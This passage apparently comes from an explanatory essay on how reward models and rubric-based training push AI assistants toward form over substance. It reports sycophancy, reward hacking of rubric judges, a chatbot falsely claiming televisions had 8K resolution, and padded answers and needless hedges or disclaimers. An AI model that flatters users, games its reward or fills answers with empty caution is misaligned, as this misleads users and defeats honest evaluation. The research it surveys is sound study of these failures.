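The penalty applies to hedging, which often helps people decide when to rely on an answer. Zhou and colleagues had people play a game in which an AI answered hard questions about capitals and the player chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. Players earned a point for relying on a right answer and lost a point for relying on a wrong one. When the AI hedged only on its wrong answers, players chose correctly 97 percent of the time. In another version, the AI expressed certainty about five wrong answers early in the game. Players averaged 76 percent in those rounds and only 86 percent later, after the AI's phrasing had become reliable again. For a third group, the AI instead hedged needlessly on five right answers. Their average fell further, to 66 percent, but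 then recovered to 98 percent. In this game, the harm from needless hedges ended when the hedges stopped, while the harm from false confidence persisted.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found a similar bias with numerical confidence scores. They added a score of 7 to 10 to one copy of an answer and a score of 0 to 3 to another. Reward models consistently favored the copy with the higher score, even when the answer had lost its original comparison. The language models they tested also reported higher confidence after preference training.

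Different instructions to raters could explain why InstructGPT hedged too much while later reward models penalized hedging. Raters' beliefs about a system also matter. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) showed in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* that changing people's beliefs about an AI agent's abilities could shift their preferences. A rater who has just read about chatbots inventing court cases might well want more warnings.

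But the two results may also concern different things. In the pumpkin answer, the assistant calls the question unanswerable and then covers every possibility, without ever saying "I'm not sure". That may look thorough, while a bare "maybe" looks weak, so a reward model could reward the pumpkin answer and still penalize the "maybe".

ChatGPT's users are also raters, and their preferences led to a different fault. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 had added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the model before release seemed to like it, but some expert testers said it felt slightly off.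 OpenAI trusted the users' response and released the model, a decision it later called wrong.

In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Its explanation was an early assessment, and because several changes were released together, outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users have little reason to give a disclaimer a thumbs-up, so training on these ratings might reduce empty caution while increasing flattery.

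### Changing one feature at a time

Ordinary preference data can't show whether raters like lists or just like the answers that happen to contain them. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, therefore made pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. They studied five features:

- **Length:** the answer uses more words without adding substance.
- **Structure:** it presents its content as a list.
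- **Jargon:** it uses technical terms that the reader doesn't need.
- **Sycophancy:** it agrees with the user and praises the question.
- **Vagueness:** it makes many general claims instead of a few specific ones.

Bharadwaj and colleagues used 100 questions for each feature. A language model rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared these two versions with each other rather than with the original, so that any side effects of rewriting would be present in both. Three people judged each pair, and the majority choice counted as the preferred answer. Four reward models, all trained on the same preference data, scored the same pairs.

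The team reports two main measures. Skew is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the version with more of the feature. Miscalibration is the share in which the reward model and the human majority choose different answers. The second measure is necessary because the two can have equal skews and still disagree often. If each chooses the flattering version in 60 of 100 pairs, they might disagree on none of the pairs or on as many as 80.

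Across the five features, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4 percent of cases, compared with the 50 percent expected from random guessing. The models scored the longer version higher in 60.1 percent of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7 percent. For jargon, the figures were 47.5 and 20.9 percent. Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated the amount of a feature with the choice between two answers. A correlation of +1 would mean that the answer with more of the feature always wins, and −1 that it always loses. The average was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people, which indicates a mild dislike of these features overall among people.

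The disagreement figure calls for some caution, because the people often disagreed with one another. The paper scores their agreement as 1 when all three chose the same answer and two thirds when they split two to one. Random choices would average 75 percent on this scale, and the actual figures were 71.9 percent for length and 74.1 percent for sycophancy. On those two features, the majority's verdict on a single pair was therefore close to random, and even a perfect reward model would often have disagreed with it. The overall rates are more reliable, since individual disagreements partly cancel out over 100 pairs.

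Agreement was highest for vagueness, at 85.7 percent, and the reward models' preferences differed from people's on more than half of those pairs. In one of the paper's examples, the specific answer explains that regular exercise reduces visceral fat and so lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. The vague one reads: "Exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health, and enhances well-being." The questions used in the experiment were about language technology research and required expert knowledge, so Bharadwaj and two colleagues judged the pairs themselves. They knew the experiment's purpose, which may have made them harder on vague answers than other experts would be.

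If the result holds up, it matters more for procedural ritualism than the other four do. A vague answer looks careful and comprehensive, is hard to prove wrong, and leaves the user with little to act on. The pumpkin answer fits this description, and so does the first section's list of eleven causes of dizziness, although each item is specific. A reward model that penalizes "I'm not sure" but favors vagueness would teach a policy to avoid commitment without admitting doubt.

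People do like lists. The reward models chose the structured version in 89.5 percent of pairs, people chose it about as often, and the two disagreed in only about 15 percent of cases. In a sample of the reward models' training data, raters picked the structured answer 65.5 percent of the time when only one of the two was structured. A numbered list makes a recipe easier to follow, so rewarding lists is not simply an error. But these choices show only what people like to look at, and someone may prefer a list of considerations without making a better decision with it than with a paragraph.

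When Bharadwaj and colleagues used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges, the models favored the sycophantic version in roughly 75 to 85 percent of pairs, while people favored it in about half.

### How little data it takes

A reward model can learn to prefer formatting from very few examples. Zhang and colleagues started with about 71,600 comparisons, deleted those that contained the format they were studying, and trained a reward model on the rest. The model was almost neutral, choosing answers with lists over the same answers without them 51 percent of the time. They then added comparisons in which the answer with a list always beat an otherwise identical answer without one. When these made up 0.7 percent of the data, at most about 500 pairs, the reward model chose lists 77.5 percent of the time. Even 0.14 percent, at most about 100 pairs, raised the rate to 71.5 percent.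 When comparisons favoring bold text made up 0.7 percent of the data, the rate at which the model chose bold text rose from 57.5 to 88 percent.

These figures are striking partly because Zhang and colleagues had removed every other comparison involving lists. The added pairs were the reward model's only evidence about lists, and they all showed the same preference. In ordinary data, where lists sometimes win and sometimes lose, a few hundred biased pairs would probably matter less. Still, the result shows that a consistent preference can strongly affect a reward model even when it concerns a tiny part of the data. Instructions to labelers could easily produce such a preference, for example if a guideline about medical disclaimers applied to one question in 200.

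Policies trained on the biased rewards produced more bold text and more lists. The effect was stronger when the policy kept writing new answers and receiving scores for them than when it learned from one fixed batch. After a first round on 20,000 requests, the repeated method had already produced about as much bias as the fixed batch did with 60,000, and later rounds added more. Under repeated scoring, the policy is also rewarded for each new list it adds during training, which a fixed batch doesn't include.

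Stronger reward models have not solved the problem. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the one at the top of a leading benchmark. The oldest was the OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had used. The paper proposed a ranking of hedged and unhedged answers much like OpenAI's in the first section. All five models violated it by favoring unhedged wrong answers over hedged ones. When the right answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6 percent.

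The oldest reward model scored wordy answers higher, as earlier research would suggest. Several of the newer ones scored short answers higher. Their developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for long answers and apparently went too far, so these models were more likely to reject a correct answer to a grade-school math problem if it was wordy. A policy trained on their scores would learn to be brief even where a longer explanation would help.

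All five models also rewarded agreement with the user. Fein and colleagues took only questions that a reward model answered correctly without help and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favored the wrong suggestion in 24 to 63 percent of cases.

The study tested reward models but did not train policies on them, so it can't show how much of each bias reaches an assistant. Most of its questions had answers that a program could check, unlike requests for advice, where empty forms are more likely to earn approval. But it suggests that reward models in 2026 penalized hedges more often than they rewarded them. If so, the heavy hedging of early assistants came more from particular instructions and example answers than from any general tendency of training on approval.

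### Paying less for form

Most remedies try to lower the reward for form. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to give separate scores for quality and formatting, which brought its preference for lists down from 92.5 percent to the mid-50s with little loss of accuracy. Deleting the comparisons that contained lists or bold text worked less well. It removed 57 percent of their data, and the resulting reward model was worse at judging answers.

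Bharadwaj and colleagues added data instead of deleting it. They looked for comparisons in which neither answer had a certain feature, had a language model add the feature to the losing answer, and trained the reward model to keep choosing the original winner. The reward model thus saw padded, vague or flattering answers lose. Between 500 and 1,000 such pairs per feature reduced the average disagreement with people from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, and scores on a general benchmark barely changed. The average conceals large differences:

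| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance would produce. The reward models' disagreement with people over structure and sycophancy may have increased slightly. Before the new training, the reward models had favored lists about as often as people did and sycophantic answers somewhat less often, so a further penalty moved them away from human judgments.

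A blanket penalty would be particularly bad for hedges, because a hedge should raise the score of a wrong answer and lower the score of a right one. To train a reward model to do this, Leng and colleagues attached high and low confidence scores to both answers in each comparison, then taught the model to favor high confidence on the winning answer and low confidence on the losing one. On grade-school math problems, this reduced one policy's calibration error, the gap between its stated confidence and how often it was right, by 6.44 points, while its accuracy rose by 2.73 points.

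Fein and colleagues changed the reward model's internal calculations without changing its training data. A reward model represents each answer as a long list of numbers before it produces a score. The researchers averaged these numbers over many hedged answers, then over the same answers without the hedge. They treated the difference between the two averages as the direction for hedging and removed that component from each answer's numbers before scoring. Afterward, each reward model favored plain answers on the questions it had ranked correctly and hedged answers on the questions it had ranked wrongly. Its accuracy on a general benchmark did not fall. The same method reduced the length bias but failed for sycophancy, because removing the direction for agreement also made the models less likely to favor agreement with users who were right.

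### Feedback after the outcome

None of these methods helps a rater see whether the advice was any good. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to do that with reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), which asks for a rating only after the rater has seen a simulation of what the advice led to. They simulated the outcomes because waiting for real ones would be slow, and letting people suffer from bad advice would be unethical.

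Their main experiment took place in an imaginary online shop. A customer might want a television with 8K resolution and have three models to choose from. The chatbot could see all the models' features, but the customer had to ask about them. A language model played the customer, talked to the chatbot, and then bought one television or none. In ordinary training, the customer rated the chatbot right after the conversation. In hindsight training, the customer first found out whether the purchase met the requirement.

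Liang and colleagues also calculated how well the customer had actually done. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. A suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to the cheapest suitable option. During ordinary training the customers' satisfaction rose steadily while this score fell below zero. One chatbot trained this way claimed that two of the televisions had 8K resolution, while the version trained with hindsight correctly said that none did.

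The simulated outcome depends on what the customer bought, not on how the chatbot described the product, so the chatbot can't earn a better rating by raising the customer's hopes. Liang and colleagues argue that this advantage remains even when the simulation is inaccurate, because the chatbot can't exploit the errors through what it tells the customer.

They then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people:

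| Measure | Ordinary feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| How well the customer did (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64 percent | 23 percent |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally at first. A developer who collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the one that told the truth. In the effort example's terms, q was close to zero until the outcome occurred.

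The participants were real, but the feedback used in training came from a language model, and the chatbots' replies in the human test were written in advance. Hindsight is also easy in the shop scenario, because a television either has 8K resolution or doesn't. To simulate what happens to the dizzy user, a model would need to identify the cause of the dizziness, and then it could have told the user the cause without the simulation.

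Hindsight may do less to correct needless caution than to correct overpromising, which was the shop chatbot's failure. In the human test, buyers learned whether their purchase was suitable, but people who bought nothing received no further information. Someone put off a suitable television by a needless warning would not have found out that the warning was needless, and would have had no reason to lower the rating. Liang and colleagues also trained a version in which the rater sees all the hidden information, which would expose such a mistake, but that information is often missing outside a simulation. A patient who sees a doctor on a chatbot's advice and turns out to be healthy may be grateful for the advice even if it was unnecessary.

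Even with complete information, developers must decide how much worse a harmful answer is than a useless one. In the shop, a bad purchase loses as much as the best possible purchase earns. Suppose instead that a good medical answer earned 1 point, a refusal to advise earned nothing and a harmful answer lost 10 points. A model that maximized its average score would then give advice only when it was more than about 91 percent sure of being right. Whether its refusals were excessive would depend on whether 10 points was a fair penalty for the harm.

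## When the reward is a checklist

A developer who thinks missing an emergency is ten times worse than forgetting a reminder can weight the rubric's criteria accordingly. A rubric could reduce procedural ritualism by including criteria for substance that a rater would overlook. But it could also encourage ritualism, because some criteria are far easier to meet than others, and a model can earn points on the easy ones without doing the task.

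### From criteria to a score

One round of training has five steps:

1. Someone writes a rubric for a request. Physicians have written some medical rubrics, but language models write many of those used in training, because a training set can contain more than 10,000 requests.
2. The policy writes several answers to the request, often 8 or 16.
3. A judge, usually another language model, reads each answer and decides, yes or no, whether it meets each criterion.
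4. A program adds up the weights of the criteria that the answer met and divides by the total weight.
5. The training algorithm compares the answers with one another and makes the better-scoring ones more likely.

The fourth step gives

reward = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₘ)

where w is the weight of a criterion and s is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. Some rubrics also contain penalty criteria, which lower the reward when an answer does something undesirable.

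*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reproduces part of a rubric for a medical question. A user who has been in a car accident asks what could be causing their neck and abdominal pain. The rubric has 32 criteria worth 233 points. An answer earns 10 points for listing concrete warning signs, 9 for avoiding a single certain diagnosis, and 7 for describing whiplash or muscle strain as common injuries. It also earns 8 for stating that the pain came after a car accident, which the user has just said.

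The fifth step can give trivial criteria a lot of influence. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), takes each answer's reward, subtracts the average for its group, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose seven of eight answers score 0.50 and the eighth scores 0.53 because it adds a reminder to drink water. GRPO pushes the policy toward the eighth answer just as hard as if it had scored 0.80. If none of the eight answers gets the diagnosis right, the policy can learn only from the reminder.

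### HealthBench

Much of the evidence about checklists comes from HealthBench, a test of medical conversations that OpenAI introduced in 2025. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop it. *Medmarks* (2026) reports that it contains 5,000 conversations, most of them synthetic, and 48,562 criteria. HealthBench Hard is a smaller set of 1,000 difficult conversations.

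Most of the HealthBench criteria apply to only one conversation. But 34 consensus criteria, which several physicians validated for critical behaviors such as emergency referrals, apply across 3,671 of the conversations. These come close to testing whether a form serves its purpose. Under one of them, an answer that contains an emergency referral can still fail if the referral is so verbose, unclear or indirect that it could distract the user from seeking care.

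### Why developers adopted rubrics

Unlike a reward model's single score, a rubric shows which criteria an answer met. It also gives an AI judge criteria to check. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user wants "Hello how are you doing?" in Spanish. One answer was a correct translation and the other mixed fragments of several languages. Without a checklist, the judge gave both answers 100 out of 100. With a checklist that included accuracy and completeness, it gave the correct translation 95 and the other answer 0.

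To produce checklists for 130,000 requests, the researchers had several models answer each request and then had a larger model list the ways an answer could fail. They used the checklists to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model with 7 billion parameters, and compared the result with training on two reward models and on judges without checklists. Only checklists improved the model on all five benchmarks. On FollowBench, which tests whether answers satisfy all the constraints in a request, checklists raised the success rate from 71.4 to 75.3 percent, while the reward models lowered it to 69.5 and 70.4. On AlpacaEval, which tests general requests, training on one of the reward models did much better than training on checklists, with a win rate of 44.8 percent against 36.2.

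Checklists did best, then, on requests that state their own requirements. The training was also gentler than the five steps above, because the judge scored each criterion from 0 to 100 and the policy learned from a fixed set of answer pairs, not from the scores of new answers it wrote during training. Even so, the model in early runs sometimes wrote a high-level overview of an answer instead of the answer. Viswanathan and colleagues then added a requirement to every checklist that the answer address the request directly, without unnecessary information.

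### A judge that gives too much credit

Training on a rubric can fail because the judge gives an answer credit for criteria it doesn't meet, or because the rubric leaves out something important. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured these two problems separately.

For the judge's errors, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three leading models, which played no part in the training, graded the same answers against the same rubrics. On medical answers the weak judge agreed with the panel on 83 percent of criteria and the strong judge on 92 percent. Every 25 training steps, the team looked at the criteria for which the policy had just begun to earn credit. They calculated what share of this new credit, by weight, all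 three panel members rejected:

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39 to 65 percent | rose from 63 to 75 percent |
| Strong | 15 to 21 percent, no upward trend | 19 to 28 percent, no upward trend |

Late in training with the weak judge, most of the new credit was undeserved. These figures cover only new credit, so they overstate how wrong the judge was about an answer as a whole. But the model trained with the weak judge also got worse on HealthBench, losing a quarter of its gain after step 200. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed about the same rise in false credit.

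The two judges made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, though the weak one made about seven times as many. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or mentioned the right topic without making the specific claim.

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) gives an example that fits the definition of procedural ritualism well. A patient who has had a stent fitted asks how often to go for checkups, and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the assistant to ask where the patient lives. The assistant says that guidelines differ between regions but doesn't ask where the patient lives or give a schedule, and the judge marks the criterion as met.

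To test how common this is, they took 1,000 answers from training and had a stronger model delete whatever satisfied a particular criterion, leaving the generic statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit for the criterion in 82.0 percent of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8 percent. Some deletions may have been incomplete, but probably not most. If an answer earns the same credit without the deleted content, training gives the model no incentive to include it. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), some trained answers simply claimed to be correct or to meet the rubric, and the researchers had to regrade them with instructions not to reward such claims alone.

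### A rubric that leaves things out

A better judge reduces false credit but can't enforce a criterion that isn't in the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge with those from the original, untrained model. With the rubric, the panel members preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of requests. Without it, the same models preferred the original on 78.4 percent.

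The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities. After training, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The overall rating fell by 1.02.

In a sample of the training rubrics, 90.2 percent of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, and only 8.6 percent rewarded correctness or the absence of a fault. This is probably because it's easier to list what an answer should contain than all the ways it could go wrong. During training, the share of presence criteria the model met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while its score on the other criteria fell from 51.6 to 49.6. Mahmoud and colleagues note that a model can satisfy the safety criteria by appending boilerplate disclaimers, but they did not measure how often it did so. They describe the link between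 the rubrics' makeup and the decline in quality as a correlation.

The preference for the original model also depends partly on the instructions the panel received. For judging without a rubric, the team told the panel to favor concise answers and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter answer that is fully accurate. That is a sensible standard for medical advice, but a panel that gave more weight to thoroughness might have scored the trained model higher.

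One response is to look for gaps in the rubric in advance. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model write bad answers that would earn full marks, then revised the rubric until it caught them.

### Equal reward for unequal cost

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem to a more basic step, adding the criterion scores together. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical rubrics, then measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on criteria written for each conversation, which resemble those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on the physicians' consensus criteria, which were not used in training. In the smaller model, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Published work usually reports only coverage, and by that measure the model improved.

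The trained model's answers were about four times as long as before. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One was the criterion about referrals that distract the user from seeking care. The other required the answer either to ask for the information needed to decide whether the baby needs emergency care or to give guidance for each likely situation. In another conversation, the advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters, and a frightened parent or a patient in danger might have stopped reading before then.

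The paper's explanation starts with the weighted sum, which gives each criterion a fixed number of points however hard it is to meet. A correct decision about whether someone needs emergency care may get the same points as a reminder to stay hydrated, but the decision takes clinical reasoning that a small model often lacks, while the reminder is easy to produce. A policy that maximizes its average reward will therefore gain the points for reminders first. Form can be rewarded over substance here even if the judge notices everything, because substance is harder for the model to produce, whereas in the previous section's effort example it happened because raters often failed to notice substance.

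This is closer to Merton's case of the unreachable goal than to his case of over-learned rules, because the model falls back on easy criteria when it can't make the decision. But here the checklist rewards meeting the easy criteria whether or not the model can reach the goal.

The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical requests and recorded how each edit changed the reward on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without analyzing it added 7.3 points. Deleting the key advice lowered the reward by 0.9, which is less than the 1.1-point change from paraphrasing an answer. Recommending a risky test that the patient didn't need added 0.3. An answer that dropped the key advice and named one more item would have scored higher than the original.

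Correct, relevant additions that nobody had asked for gained more than hollow ones. In medicine they gained 22.7 points, about three times as much as naming an item, so some of the extra length in the trained answers was probably real information. This information still did harm if it hid the decision, but filling an answer with accurate, unrequested facts is a different fault from filling it with empty warnings, and the appropriateness score doesn't separate the two.

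### How far the collapse extends

The size of the drop depends heavily on the judge. Appropriateness fell 28.1 points when scored by the main judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but only 8.2 when scored by a judge from the same family as the one used in training. The second judge often passed long answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed. On a measure of agreement with physicians' verdicts, where 1 is perfect, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.62 and the average physician scored 0.65. The gap was wider on complex responses, at 0.45 against 0.57. No physician graded the trained model's answers, so the direction of the change is better established than its size.

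The collapse was also worst in medicine. The researchers trained separate models for science, dialogue and writing, and scored all four models on general criteria such as whether the answer addresses the main request first and includes only helpful material. Appropriateness by this measure fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. In blind comparisons without a rubric, two AI judges almost always preferred the trained model's writing. The paper does not establish why writing differed, but part of the reason may be that its writing rubrics gave almost no credit for naming an item.

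The untrained model's answers were also poor. They failed most of the specific requirements, and they scored well on appropriateness partly because they were conservative. Someone who asked about a fever would have got a shorter, more focused answer, but it might have left out much of what a physician would mention. Training would be an improvement if it raised coverage without making the decision harder to find.

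All these models are small, but padding doesn't seem to be confined to small models. According to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, developers of leading models now penalize longer answers when they report results on HealthBench. Still, the medical decision is easier for a leading assistant, which should make it less prone to collecting points elsewhere.

### Criteria that must hold together

If adding up separate criteria is the problem, one remedy is to give credit only when an answer meets every criterion in a group. Suppose a rubric for the baby's fever has ten criteria of equal weight. Four concern triage, which means judging how urgent the case is. They require the answer to take the baby's age into account, name warning signs, say how to check the temperature, and state clearly whether the baby needs to see a doctor now. The other six concern fluids, clothing, common causes and so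 on.

A long answer that meets every criterion except the decision about the doctor scores 0.9, and a short answer that meets only the four triage criteria scores 0.4. Suppose the four triage criteria form one group, the other six form two groups of three, and each group earns its combined weight only if all its criteria are met. The long answer then loses the whole triage group and scores 0.6, while the short answer still scores 0.4. Grouping cuts the long answer's lead from 0.5 to 0.2, but the long answer still wins because the group rewards add up, just as the rewards for single criteria did.

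Heavier weights alone don't solve this either. Without groups, the long answer would still win, 0.83 to 0.67, even if each triage criterion counted three times as much as each of the others, because it meets three of the four triage criteria. With groups, doubling the triage weights would be enough to put the short answer ahead, 0.57 to 0.43.

Grouping also makes the hardest criterion the most valuable one for the policy to improve. Suppose the policy meets each of the three easier triage criteria 90 percent of the time and the decision criterion 20 percent of the time, all independently. Under the plain sum, a gain of ten percentage points on any criterion adds 0.01 to the average reward. Under grouping, the same gain on the decision adds 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.9³, or about 0.029. On an easier criterion it adds only about 0.006, because the answer usually still fails on the decision.

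*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes ProRubric, a method in which a language model sorts each rubric's criteria into two to five such groups before training and rewrites each group as a short description. The 32 criteria for the car accident became four groups: recognizing an emergency, explaining possible causes, describing the tests to expect, and communicating clearly. Each description ends with a failure clause, which names a flaw that loses the answer all credit for that group, whatever else it contains. For example, an answer gets no credit for the emergency group if it presents the situation as non-urgent.

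The researchers compared this with several other changes to the reward:

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Separate criteria, added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Separate criteria, critical ones weighted three times as heavily | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Separate criteria, response limit halved | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 |
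| Same criteria, one overall score from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric (rewritten groups with failure clauses) | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Shorter answers and heavier weights barely improved appropriateness, but every change to how the criteria were added up helped. Strict grouping wasn't essential, since a judge who read the whole checklist and gave one overall score did about as well. When asked about the baby's fever, the ProRubric model wrote 5,277 characters, about half as many as before, and met both physician criteria. But it still scored well below the untrained model on appropriateness, and its answers were still about three times as long, as the ten-criteria example would suggest.

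A heavier penalty for drifting from the starting model brought appropriateness back to 49.3, but coverage then rose only to 28.4, so the penalty preserved appropriateness mostly by limiting what the model learned. Training another copy to imitate ready-made answers, each the best of six according to its rubric, worked better. It raised appropriateness to 66.3 and also raised coverage, although the model got worse at science exam questions. The quality of the ready-made answers may explain some of this, but the result still suggests that a rubric can be good for choosing among finished answers and yet be a bad target for a policy trained to keep raising its score.

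Removing the failure clauses lowered appropriateness by only 2.3 points, so they contributed little to the total. They matter most for harms that no criterion covers. In the editing test, adding a needless risky test raised the score by 0.3 points under the plain sum but lowered it by 5.8 under ProRubric. Deleting the key advice still lowered the score by only 2.2 under ProRubric, perhaps because many of the untrained model's answers had already failed the group containing that advice.

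A failure clause can also enforce a ritual. In the car accident rubric, the communication group fails if the answer ends without a summary that reinforces the key safety message. A closing summary may help in a long answer, but in a three-sentence answer it only repeats what the user has just read. A model that leaves it out loses the credit for the whole group under the failure clause, rather than the few points it would lose under the plain sum.

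### Dropping criteria and penalizing padding

Many rubrics share generic criteria, such as "well-organized", which a policy can satisfy by opening every answer with a tidy bulleted summary. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random part of the rubric at each training step before calculating the reward, using the same reduced list for all the answers to a request. They didn't change the remaining criteria or how the scores were added up. With this method, a shortcut that satisfies one generic criterion earns reward only when that criterion remains on the list.

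They trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and graded them with both the training judge and a stronger one. When no criteria were dropped, the largest model's score on HealthBench Hard peaked at 31.2 percent with the stronger judge and then declined, while its score with the training judge kept climbing to 72. Answers from late in training consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists. Dropping about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2 to 30.1 in medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 in science. Dropping 30 to 50 percent of the criteria worked best, and dropping 60 percent was slightly worse than dropping none.

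Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the largest model fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 with it. In the ten-criteria example, if a program removes five of the criteria at random, the long answer still scores 0.9 on average and the short one 0.4. Dropout makes it harder for a policy to rely on any single trick, but an answer that collects many easy points still scores higher than one that makes the right decision.

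Neither grouping nor dropout directly penalizes useless sentences. A simple way to do so is to add a general criterion about staying on the subject. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested one such criterion, which covered answering the question, staying in scope and suiting the user. Adding it raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2 under the plain sum and from 36.8 to 43.1 under ProRubric. But the training judge used it mostly to penalize padding. The judge failed 54.0 percent of the untrained model's original answers on this criterion, 81.7 percent after the researchers padded them with terms from the rubric, and only 57.1 percent after they deleted the key sentence.

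Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, built the charge into the formula. They split each answer into units of about a sentence, and a judge decided whether each unit was both necessary and factually correct. The share that passed is the answer's precision. The reward combines precision with coverage in a weighted harmonic mean, which stays low if either one is low. With equal weights,

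reward = 2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage)

An answer with coverage of 0.9 and precision of 0.3 would score 0.45, while one with coverage of 0.6 and precision of 0.8 would score 0.69. Repetition doesn't help, because sentences that address the same criterion share the credit for it. Five warnings to see a doctor would each get a fifth of the credit, and some or all could fall below the threshold for counting as necessary.

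With the usual reward, the trained model's medical answers beat the untrained model's in only 10.6 percent of comparisons. Adding precision to the reward raised this to 68.0 percent, with similar coverage. The judge used the same instructions as Mahmoud and colleagues' panel. Those instructions favor short, accurate answers, so the method did well on a standard close to the one used in training.

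The precision reward would discourage most empty disclaimers, because the judge counts a sentence as unnecessary if it addresses no criterion in the rubric. But if the rubric for the dizzy user's question included a criterion such as "states that the assistant is not a doctor", the judge would count the disclaimer as necessary and correct, and the model would learn to include it whether or not it helped anyone.

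## How to tell a useful norm from an empty procedure

To find out whether such a disclaimer helps anyone, researchers have to compare outcomes with and without it. A useful norm improves outcomes when an assistant uses it, while an empty procedure is one the assistant could drop without making outcomes worse. The most direct test is therefore to remove the practice and measure the outcomes, but this also takes the most work. Four easier tests can help explain the result or suggest which practices are worth testing this way.

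Hospitals have had a similar problem with the surgical safety checklist, which the World Health Organization introduced in 2008. The surgical team confirms its 19 items aloud before anesthesia, before the first incision, and before the patient leaves the room. The items include confirming the patient's identity, counting the sponges, and introducing everyone by name. Researchers have studied which boxes teams tick, which steps they perform, and what happens to their patients, so the checklist shows how the tests work in practice.

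### Does the form appear where it is needed?

Suppose 1,000 people ask about their health, and 100 of them have something serious. One assistant warns almost everyone to see a doctor, and another warns selectively:

| | Warns almost everyone | Warns selectively |
|---|---|---|
| Serious questions that get a warning | 97 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Other questions that get a warning | 873 of 900 | 90 of 900 |
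| Chance that a question with a warning is serious | 10 percent | 50 percent |
| Chance that a question without a warning is serious | 10 percent | 1.2 percent |

The first assistant's warnings are uninformative, because the chance of a serious problem is 10 percent with or without one. The chance is 50 percent when the second assistant gives a warning. However, the second assistant misses seven more serious cases, and a developer might reasonably consider that too many.

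Physicians would sort the questions by seriousness, using only what each user wrote. Researchers would then compare how often the serious and less serious questions got a warning. They should not use the 50 percent figure, because it depends on how common serious cases are. If only 10 of the 1,000 questions were serious, the selective assistant would warn 9 of those people and 99 of the others, so only about 8 percent of its warnings would go to people with a serious problem.

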